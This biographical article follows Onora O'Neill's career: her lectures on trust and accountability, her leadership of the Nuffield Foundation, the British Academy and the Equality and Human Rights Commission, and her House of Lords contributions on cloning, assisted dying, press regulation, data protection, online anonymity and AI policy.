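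More trust is not always good, since con artists depend on being trusted. The aim is to trust people who are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and not those who aren't. In a later Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90 per cent of people trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent trusted journalists. The poll measured whom people trust, not whether that trust is deserved. She told the Holberg Prize in 2017 that such polls have "absolutely no point" as a guide to where to place trust in complex matters.

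O'Neill objected to how governments pursued accountability. Ministers and regulators had given schools, hospitals and universities hundreds of targets, chosen partly because they were easy to measure. A school that needs more A grades has a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest papers. A hospital that has to shorten its waiting list has a reason to do quick operations before urgent ones. Some targets also conflicted, as when the government wanted universities to admit half of all young people without any drop in standards. Professionals responded to these incentives, as intended, and the public then blamed them for it. The targets were supposed to make professionals answerable to the public, but in practice they answered to regulators and funders.

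O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which an institution would have some freedom to govern itself within a framework of financial and other reporting. It would explain its successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge them. She doubts that openness is a substitute, because a head teacher who knows parents will read a reference may write a bland one. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does, so people need information they can check and trace to its source.

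The lectures won her admirers among university staff, who were tired of league tables, and even the *Sun* welcomed the debate. A 90-year-old blind woman wrote to say that her nursing home had held a seminar after each lecture.

Warnock admired them too, but made a serious objection to the argument from behaviour. Someone with appendicitis has to go to a surgeon, whatever she thinks of surgeons. Warnock thought relying on professionals whom we only half believe is "ultimately destructive" of a good society and turns people into cynics. In November 2008 O'Neill heard a different reply at a panel discussion reported in the British Academy's *Trust in Public Life*. Another speaker argued that moderate suspicion of power is healthy, and that the real problem is what the public expects people in public life to achieve.

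Warnock is right that using a service isn't the same as trusting it. O'Neill's examples show that the polls don't prove that trust had collapsed, but they don't show that trust was healthy. She also argues that reports of mistrust are weak evidence, then treats their growth as a sign that the new accountability was failing. She says she is judging the reforms by their own standards, which is fair against anyone who promised that targets would restore trust, but doesn't show that the targets caused the suspicion.

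Later research only partly supports O'Neill's criticism of targets. They distort work, as she said, but abolishing them can also make services worse. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found in 2006 that some English ambulance services had recorded suspiciously many response times just under the eight-minute target. But Carol Propper and colleagues found in 2008 that long hospital waits had fallen faster in England than in Scotland, which enforced its targets less harshly. When Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, its exam results fell behind England's.

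By 2020 O'Neill had partly revised her diagnosis. She told Times Higher Education that there was "probably more evidence for a crisis of trust" than in 2002, because so much communication now passes through digital intermediaries, and skilful targeting can gradually make an invented claim seem plausible. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, credited the lectures with predicting today's loss of trust in institutions, which makes them sound more pessimistic than they were. O'Neill had warned that intrusive controls might one day cause a real crisis, but her main point in 2002 was that nobody had shown there was one.

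### The Nuffield Foundation and the British Academy

O'Neill chaired the Nuffield Foundation's trustees from 1998 to 2010. Lord Nuffield, the car manufacturer, had endowed the charity in 1943, and its trustees decide which research to pay for, mostly in education and social policy. The largest education project of her time was a six-year review of teaching for 14- to 19-year-olds in England and Wales, led by the philosopher Richard Pring. In 2009 Pring's team complained that the language of targets and performance management had crowded out any discussion of what education is for. O'Neill had said much the same in 2002, but Pring's team, not the trustees, wrote the review's conclusions.

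From 2005 to 2009, O'Neill led the British Academy, which elects distinguished scholars as fellows and awards research grants. Early in her presidency, the government proposed judging university research mainly by statistics, such as grant income, instead of by panels of academics. An Academy working group under the political theorist Albert Weale defended expert judgement in 2007. Many other bodies also objected, and the government eventually kept the panels. A second Academy report, in 2008, argued that ministers made too little use of the humanities and social sciences. O'Neill has said that the proportion of women among the fellows rose over the years to a "perfectly satisfactory level" without positive discrimination.

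### Taking over the EHRC

Three years after leaving the Academy, O'Neill took on a much more exposed job as chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). Glaze reported in the *Independent* on 3 October 2012 that she was in line for the post. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, questioned her on 16 October and endorsed her on 18 October, according to the UK Parliament's *Appointment of Chair of Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2012). Maria Miller, the minister responsible, appointed her the same day. Miller's *Ministerial Written Statement* (2012) sets her term from 12 November 2012 to 31 March 2016. The job took up to 100 days a year, according to the government's press release, *New Chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission*.

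She inherited an organisation that was shrinking fast. Parliament had created the EHRC by merging the bodies for race, sex and disability, and adding human rights and other kinds of discrimination to its remit. It opened in 2007, and for its first few years auditors would not fully approve its accounts because it could not show how some of its grants had been spent. After a review in 2010, the coalition government took away its grants budget and telephone helpline. The National Audit Office's *Briefing for the Women and Equalities Committee* (2017) reports that the EHRC's spending fell by 68 per cent, from £63.6 million in 2008–09 to £20.3 million in 2015–16.

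In *Open letter on future of the EHRC* (Ariss, Veale and colleagues, 2012), published the day after O'Neill's hearing, representatives of 23 charities, unions and campaign groups welcomed her but warned that a bill then before the Commons would leave the Commission much weaker. They also quoted a UN warning that the Commission's new arrangements with ministers limited its freedom to set its own priorities. O'Neill wrote to the Joint Committee about the bill in a letter published on 29 November 2012, less than three weeks after she started. The bill would have repealed the Commission's general duty to work towards a society without prejudice. After a campaign led by the disabled peer Jane Campbell, the House of Lords twice voted to keep the duty, and the government gave way in April 2013. The Commission still lost its power to arrange conciliation.

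In January 2013 Miller announced a smaller board and a core budget of £17.1 million a year. O'Neill had discussed the figure with Miller, and said in the government's announcement, *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2013), that she was pleased with a settlement that would let the Commission keep working effectively "in all our roles". Sarah Veale of the Trades Union Congress, one of the letter's signatories, joined the new board.

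| Year | Net spending | Staff on 31 March | Legal actions won (target 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | £24.7 million | 217 | 79% |
| 2013–14 | £18.7 million | 205 | 62% |
| 2014–15 | £19.3 million | 203 | 79% |

These figures come from the annual report of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (2013) and the two annual reports that followed. The steepest cut in staff, from 330 to 217, came in the financial year in which O'Neill arrived, and much of it resulted from decisions made before her appointment.

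The chair leads a board that approves the Commission's strategy and checks the results, while a chief executive runs it from day to day, manages the staff and is accountable for its spending. Mark Hammond was chief executive for most of O'Neill's term, followed by Rebecca Hilsenrath. O'Neill described the Commission's powers to MPs in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015). It can hold inquiries, investigate organisations it suspects of breaking equality law, and support or join court cases that may clarify that law. It also reports to the UN on how well the UK keeps its human rights treaties. It doesn't issue regulations, impose fines or act as an ombudsman for individual complaints.

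The job put O'Neill in charge of enforcing rights after she had argued for three decades that ethics should start from obligations. She saw no conflict between the two. In 2020 she told Times Higher Education that human rights do matter but "are not all that matters". A regulator can only enforce the law, so she could defend rights in that role while denying that they were the whole of ethics.

### Inquiries, court cases and a dispute with the universities

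When MPs asked where the Commission had been most effective, O'Neill chose its work on stop and search. Police forces were stopping people from ethnic minorities far more often than white people. The Commission had begun challenging the forces before she arrived, and it later worked with individual forces and trained officers with the College of Policing. She told the committee that stops had fallen by more than half without a rise in crime or a fall in conviction rates, and that the Home Secretary had then taken up the cause. The police inspectorate was also pressing for change by then, so the Commission deserves only part of the credit.

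The Equality and Human Rights Commission's largest inquiry of these years was into the deaths of hundreds of people with mental health conditions in prisons, police cells and hospitals. In February 2015 it concluded that institutions had repeatedly failed to learn from earlier deaths, and it published twelve practical steps for staff. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, added these steps to its inspections. An inquiry into the cleaning industry reported unpaid wages, harassment and bullying, and led to a task force with employers. The Commission also opened an investigation into how the Metropolitan Police dealt with discrimination complaints from its own staff (Equality and Human Rights Commission, 2015). The investigation was still going on when O'Neill left.

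The dispute with the universities began in November 2013, when Universities UK, which represents vice-chancellors, published guidance on visiting speakers. It suggested that a university could let men and women sit separately if a religious speaker asked. Hammond said publicly that this was unlawful, and Universities UK withdrew the guidance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (2014) counted the episode as a success and later published its own guidance, which accepted segregation for religious worship but not for lectures.

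Winning in court did not always change much. In 2013 the Commission joined a case brought by disabled people against the closure of the Independent Living Fund, which helped them pay for care at home. The Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had not properly considered their equality duty. Ministers reconsidered, made the same decision, and closed the fund in 2015.

O'Neill gave MPs the example of Christopher Stott, who used a wheelchair and had arranged to sit beside his wife on a flight so that she could help him. The airline seated them apart. The Supreme Court agreed that he had been treated badly but could not award him damages, because an international treaty, the Montreal Convention, governs what happens on board. The Commission produced a leaflet on disabled passengers' rights, and O'Neill thought that any further progress would depend on persuading the airlines.

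Her last big publication as chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission was *Is Britain Fairer?* (2015), a review that the law requires every five years. According to the summary in Equally Ours' *Equality and Human Rights Commission*, life had become fairer for many people but had got worse on many fronts for the young and for poor white boys. One MP praised the report but complained that it offered no policy answer. O'Neill said it was meant to set out the gaps, without judging which were due to discrimination.

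### Was the Commission too gentle?

With less money, the Commission relied on what O'Neill called "partnership working", which she admitted was sometimes "slightly adversarial". It explained the law to an organisation, helped it to comply and kept formal powers in reserve. She said initial hostility often turned into enthusiasm. In 2015–16 the Commission made seven formal agreements with organisations and had one investigation open, according to the National Audit Office. It gave full support to five new court cases and joined eighteen others.

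Critics thought this was too little for a national regulator. In March 2016, a week before O'Neill's term ended, a Lords committee on disability called for conciliation to be restored. It was also unhappy with the government's decision, made after an independent review in 2013, to close the Commission's Disability Committee in 2017. Half of that committee's members had to be or have been disabled. In 2019 the Women and Equalities Committee concluded that the Commission had been too hesitant to use its enforcement powers. That criticism also covers the years before and after O'Neill's term, but it seems to apply to her time too, given the low numbers for 2015–16.

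The benefit of the quieter work is harder to judge. Asked how the Commission measured its effectiveness, O'Neill told MPs that effectiveness, unlike profit, had "no single unit" and that she could only "present a narrative". Hilsenrath did cite a success rate of about 80 per cent in more than 100 legal actions over three years. The annual reports give 79, 62 and 79 per cent for those years, so the true figure was lower unless she was counting differently.

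## What has she done in the House of Lords?

O'Neill became a life peer on 25 February 1999, as Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve, of The Braid in the County of Antrim, according to The Gazette's *Crown Office* (1999). Baroness David and Lord Flowers introduced her to the House on 3 March, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament.

The Lords revises bills and questions ministers. A crossbencher can speak, propose amendments, call votes and sit on committees, as party members can. She votes without party instructions but can't rely on a party's support. The Commons can reject amendments the Lords has passed, and can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent.

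O'Neill sat on the select committee on stem cell research, which reported in 2002, and Hansard's *Ms Onora O'Neill* lists her as a speaker in the Lords debate on the report that December. UK Parliament's *Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve* lists her later committees. She helped to review the BBC's charter in 2005–06, and from 2008 to 2011 she served on two science sub-committees, whose subjects included genomic medicine and nanotechnology in food. She served longest on the sub-committee on peers' conduct, from 2010 to 2019. In 2017–18 she also sat on the Political Polling and Digital Media Committee.

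She was still a member in mid-2026. By then UK Parliament had recorded 792 votes by her, the latest on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill on 28 April 2026.

### The maiden speech

O'Neill first spoke on 28 April 1999, in a debate on human cloning called by Lord Alton, an opponent of embryo research. Scientists had recently cloned Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into another sheep's egg after removing the egg's own nucleus. Alton complained that four scientists had done much of the work for the Human Genetics Advisory Commission's 1998 report on cloning. O'Neill, by then the commission's acting chair, said she was speaking for herself.

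She opposed cloning babies because she worried that it would confuse the child's place in the family. Genetically, a girl cloned from her mother would be her mother's twin, the sister of her aunts and uncles, and the child of her grandparents. Adopted children and stepchildren can also have confusing family ties, but their parents don't plan the confusion. She didn't object that a clone would lack an identity of its own. Identical twins share their genes, and nobody doubts that they are two people.

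She was willing to allow research on cloned embryos up to the existing legal limit of 14 days, if it had a serious purpose and the donors consented freely. Until then the cells may still become one human being or twins, and she did not believe that human dignity could be at issue "before there are human individuals". This is the weakest step in the speech, because the possibility of twins doesn't prove that there is no individual yet. Some flatworms become two worms when cut in half, but each was one worm beforehand.

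She also supported research into a treatment for mitochondrial disease, which a mother passes on through the part of the egg outside the nucleus. Doctors would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a healthy donor's egg. According to Hansard (1999), Lord Rea, who spoke next, praised her "superb maiden speech" but hoped that ministers would not pass an explicit ban on cloning babies, because a good case for cloning a few might emerge one day. Parliament passed such a ban in 2001 and legalised the mitochondrial treatment in 2015.

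### Assisted dying

In 2014 Lord Falconer, a former Lord Chancellor, introduced the Assisted Dying Bill, which would let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill adults who asked for them. O'Neill thought the name was wrong. On 18 July she said that the bill did little for most dying people, who need pain relief and good care, or for those who end up on a hospital ward when they would rather die at home. The bill made an exception to the law against helping someone else to commit suicide. It did not change the law on suicide itself, which had stopped being a crime in 1961.

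O'Neill also worried that removing the offence would remove a protection. Under the existing law, the police could investigate anyone who helped someone die, and prosecutors then decided whether to bring charges, which they rarely did. She thought this worked because nobody was immune from investigation. Supporters could answer that the bill required checks before the death instead of after it. Two doctors had to approve each request and, after an amendment in November 2014, so did a judge.

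On 16 January 2015 she moved an amendment to state in the bill that it concerned "assistance with suicide". "We all believe in truth in advertising", she told the House. Falconer interrupted to say that the bill did alter the law on suicide, because it created a defence. Hansard's *Assisted Dying Bill* (2015) records O'Neill's reply that it altered the law on *assisting* suicide. She called a vote and lost. The bill ran out of time before the general election that May.

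### Auditing the press

Lord Justice Leveson led an inquiry into the press after journalists at the *News of the World* were found to have hacked people's voicemail. In 2012 he proposed that newspapers should go on regulating themselves, while a separate body checked that their regulator was fair and independent. Newspapers called this state control. O'Neill disagreed, arguing that self-regulation without a check had turned out to be "self-interested regulation". She described the proposed check as an audit, because companies in a free market run their own affairs but still have to let an outsider check their accounts.

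On 5 February 2013 the film producer Lord Puttnam tried to add a version of Leveson's scheme to the Defamation Bill, and O'Neill proposed an amendment that spelled out what independence would require. Lord McNally, the justice minister, replied that legislating now could pre-empt talks between the parties, and promised a draft royal charter the following week. O'Neill withdrew her amendment and urged peers to back Puttnam's simpler text. They did, but the parties then agreed on a charter and the Commons removed Puttnam's clause. Most national newspapers joined a new regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never applied for recognition under the charter.

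Leveson was also meant to hold a second inquiry, into dealings between newspapers and the police, once the criminal trials were over. By 2016 ministers were saying only that they would consider it. On 30 November O'Neill moved an amendment to the Policing and Crime Bill to make the Prime Minister set up an inquiry into how the police had handled complaints of corrupt dealings with newspapers. She reminded peers of ministers' promises to the victims, including families bereaved in the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster and then smeared by the police and press.

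Viscount Hailsham, a former Conservative minister, objected that most inquiries don't justify their cost. He said that everyone in public life already knew police officers and journalists colluded, and that bribery was a matter for the criminal courts, but he admitted that juries were reluctant to convict journalists. O'Neill answered that the trials had already done some of the inquiry's work and that this was "a matter of honour for the Government". Her answer seems better as far as it goes, because Hailsham treated the inquiry as a new proposal and gave no weight to the promise to hold it.

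The Lords passed her amendment, but the Commons rejected it because of the cost. On 18 January 2017 she proposed a cheaper version, under which ministers could not cancel the inquiry unless both Houses approved and its chair consented in writing. She complained that ministers were consulting the public after Parliament had already decided. Baroness Williams, the minister, pointed out that Parliament had never voted on the second inquiry, since ministers had set it up themselves. In the same debate, the human rights lawyer Lord Lester said that a distinguished former civil servant had reviewed IPSO independently. O'Neill admired the reviewer, but noted that IPSO had written his terms of reference and paid for the review. Parallel Parliament's *17 Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve debates involving the Home Office* reprints both exchanges from Hansard. She withdrew the motion, and the government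 cancelled the inquiry in 2018.

### Universities and Brexit

In early 2015 ministers were drafting guidance on how universities should help prevent terrorism, and peers feared that visiting lecturers would have to submit their texts in advance. O'Neill said that she gave about 40 such lectures a year, unpaid, and would have to stop. She compared the idea to the licensing of books that John Milton attacked in 1644, and later suggested that universities record visiting speakers instead. When the Lords considered the Higher Education and Research Bill in 2017, she opposed ranking whole universities. Ministers were about to rate each one gold, silver or bronze for teaching, but applicants can't learn from a single rating whether a university's chemistry course is better than its history course. Ministers kept the ratings but agreed to an independent review.

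O'Neill, whose father had helped Britain join the EU's forerunner, called the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU "the overwhelming constitutional issue" a month before the vote, according to Hansard's *Queen’s Speech* (2016). On 5 July, after the vote to leave, she asked whether the campaigns had been a great exercise in democracy or in "talking past one another". She blamed politicians and the media, not the voters. She said that neither side had explained what would happen if it won, and that campaigners had accused the Bank of England of partisanship for presenting evidence. She also said that the BBC had often given opposing opinions equal time without testing either.

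She also blamed social media. In Hansard's *Referendums* (2020), she concluded that crowdsourcing is a fine way to choose products but a "rotten way to source judgments". Buyers who review a kettle report separately, so their mistakes tend to cancel out. But when many people share the same claim about the EU, they add nothing to it, and the repetition may look to each of them like wide agreement.

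She ended by asking the government to reject any deal that harmed the people who had hoped Brexit would help them, or that gave up free movement between Britain and Ireland. That free movement continued after Brexit. In February 2020 she asked about disinformation in elections. Earl Howe, answering for the government, talked mostly about voter ID and postal votes, which have little to do with disinformation. He also promised rules on labelling online campaign material, which Parliament passed in 2022.

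### Data protection and inference

On 10 October 2017 O'Neill spoke on the Data Protection Bill, which accompanied the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation. She accepted that Britain needed the bill but doubted that this kind of law could protect privacy for much longer.

The law covers personal data, meaning data about a living person whom somebody can identify from it. O'Neill thought the problem was the word "can". Twenty years earlier, the main danger was that someone would leak or lose a file, so it made sense to regulate "data controllers", the organisations that decide how to use the files. Now, she said, people are more often identified by inference, much as a reader of detective stories works out the murderer from the clues. Many of the clues are in open data, which anyone may use and no data controller controls, so removing names from a file is not enough to prevent identification.

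An American case shows how such an inference works. In the 1990s Massachusetts gave researchers the hospital records of state employees, without names but with each patient's date of birth, sex and postcode. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the electoral roll of Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. The roll gave the same three details for about 54,000 voters, along with their names. Six voters had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode, so she could pick out his medical record.

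Most of the other voters were just as easy to find. Eighty years of birthdays, two sexes and the city's seven postcodes make 365 × 80 × 2 × 7 = 408,800 combinations. That is more than seven for each voter, so most voters had a combination that no other voter shared. Nobody had leaked a name from the hospital records. The method can go wrong, because many residents were not on the roll, and one of them could have had the same three details as a voter.

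O'Neill had made a similar point in June 2016 about a bill on the powers of the police and security services. She had served on a Royal United Services Institute working party that studied those powers. Critics called the bill a "snoopers' charter", but she thought the phrase archaic, because the state now had to regulate inference more than snooping. She distinguished whether others *do*, *can* and *may* look at a person's private data. She said they usually can but do not. The bill dealt only with whether certain public bodies *may* look, so it did nothing about businesses or newspapers that used the same techniques.

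O'Neill's doubt about how to regulate inference is still reasonable despite legal protections, because an inference doesn't remove any files, and the victim and the regulator may never know about it. A lawyer could reply that anyone who uses open data to identify people becomes a data controller by doing so. The Data Protection Act 2018 also made it an offence to re-identify people without the consent of the controller who had removed their names.

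She was just as sceptical about consent, which organisations often rely on when they use personal data. Someone who downloads software ticks a box to "consent" to 45 pages that he hasn't read and probably wouldn't understand. She thought this did little harm, because consumer law protects him anyway. Under the World Medical Association's Helsinki Declaration, medical researchers must make sure that participants have understood a long list of things, including how the study is funded, which is more than most people can manage. O'Neill called both kinds of consent fictions. The law uses the same word for both, and in practice privacy rules differ between industries.

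She suggested that a law based on confidentiality might work better in the long run. Confidentiality governs what one party may do with information received from another. A clinic that sends a blood sample to a laboratory could forbid the laboratory to pass on the result, even if the tube did not carry the patient's name. O'Neill wanted a broader version that did not depend on professional or commercial relationships. This would avoid arguments over whether a record "can" identify someone, and would rely less on tick-box consent. But her own hardest case was open data, and it is hard to see how confidentiality would deal with it, because nobody receives published information in confidence.

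### Who is speaking online?

In Hansard's *Freedom of Expression (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2022), O'Neill argues that "freedom of expression" favours the person who speaks or posts, whereas communication also needs someone who can understand the message and judge it. In a 2012 debate on defamation, she had argued that readers should be able to check a claim and challenge whoever made it, which they usually can't do with anonymous material. She allowed exceptions for some investigative journalism.

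Newspapers and broadcasters used to do some of this checking for their audiences. O'Neill told peers in January 2019 that the internet had removed censors, which was welcome, but had also removed editors. A newspaper that prints a libel can be sued, while an online platform generally does not have a publisher's duties, and the person who posted the libel may be impossible to trace. She made this argument in her 2020 interview with Times Higher Education and in her book *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2022), where her main concern is the anonymity of the powerful. A company or a foreign state can pay to send different messages to different voters without those voters knowing who paid.

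O'Neill criticised the government's 2019 plans for online safety because they dealt mainly with harm to individuals, such as bullying and fraud, rather than harm to democracy. The minister, Lord Ashton, replied that the plans did cover disinformation and that the Cabinet Office was working on the rest.

She was less sure of the remedy. In January 2018 she suggested making platforms liable, as publishers are, at least for posts whose source nobody could verify. By July she doubted that this would work, because platforms can move to another country and no one could read every post. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, but doesn't treat them as publishers of every post.

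Anonymity also protects people who have little power. O'Neill has answered that whistleblowers need confidentiality and someone trustworthy to receive their reports, and that dissidents under repressive regimes are a special case. But a woman in Leeds who asks strangers online how to leave a violent husband is neither a whistleblower nor a dissident, and using her real name could get her killed. This objection counts heavily against O'Neill's 2018 speeches, which partly targeted individuals who post anonymously, but much less against her position in October 2022, when she wanted to remove anonymity from technology companies and data brokers, which trade in personal data.

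### Artificial intelligence

O'Neill has had unpaid advisory roles at two university centres that study AI. Consolidate's *Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve*, an unofficial copy of her register entries, dates her place on the advisory board of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, to 9 February 2018, and her place on the board of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI to 23 April 2023. It marks neither role as ended.

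An edition of the *Register of Lords' Interests* from about late 2021 confirms the Leverhulme role but predates the Oxford one. The current register doesn't show whether she still holds either, because peers agreed in March 2025 to stop registering unpaid interests. Baroness Manningham-Buller had argued that the paperwork outweighed a small gain in openness (Hansard, 2025). *Behind closed doors* (Neilan and Riley, 2025) counted 3,738 unpaid interests that peers had registered before the change.

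She has said little in the Lords about AI itself. She came closest on 21 November 2018, in an exchange about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a new government advisory body on data and AI. She said that at a meeting on the subject the evening before, she had noticed "how readily innovation drives ethics". She added that phrases such as "data ethics" ultimately meant nothing, because ethics is about what people do. Lord Ashton agreed and said that the centre would have professional philosophers to advise it. Ministers closed the centre's advisory board in 2023.

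On 28 January 2025 O'Neill voted for amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have made AI companies obey British copyright law and disclose whose work they had used. The amendments, proposed by the crossbencher Baroness Kidron, passed by 145 votes to 126, and crossbenchers backed them by 49 to 3, according to Parallel Parliament's *Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve Alert Sample* (2025). The Commons removed them, and the final Act only requires ministers to report on the subject.
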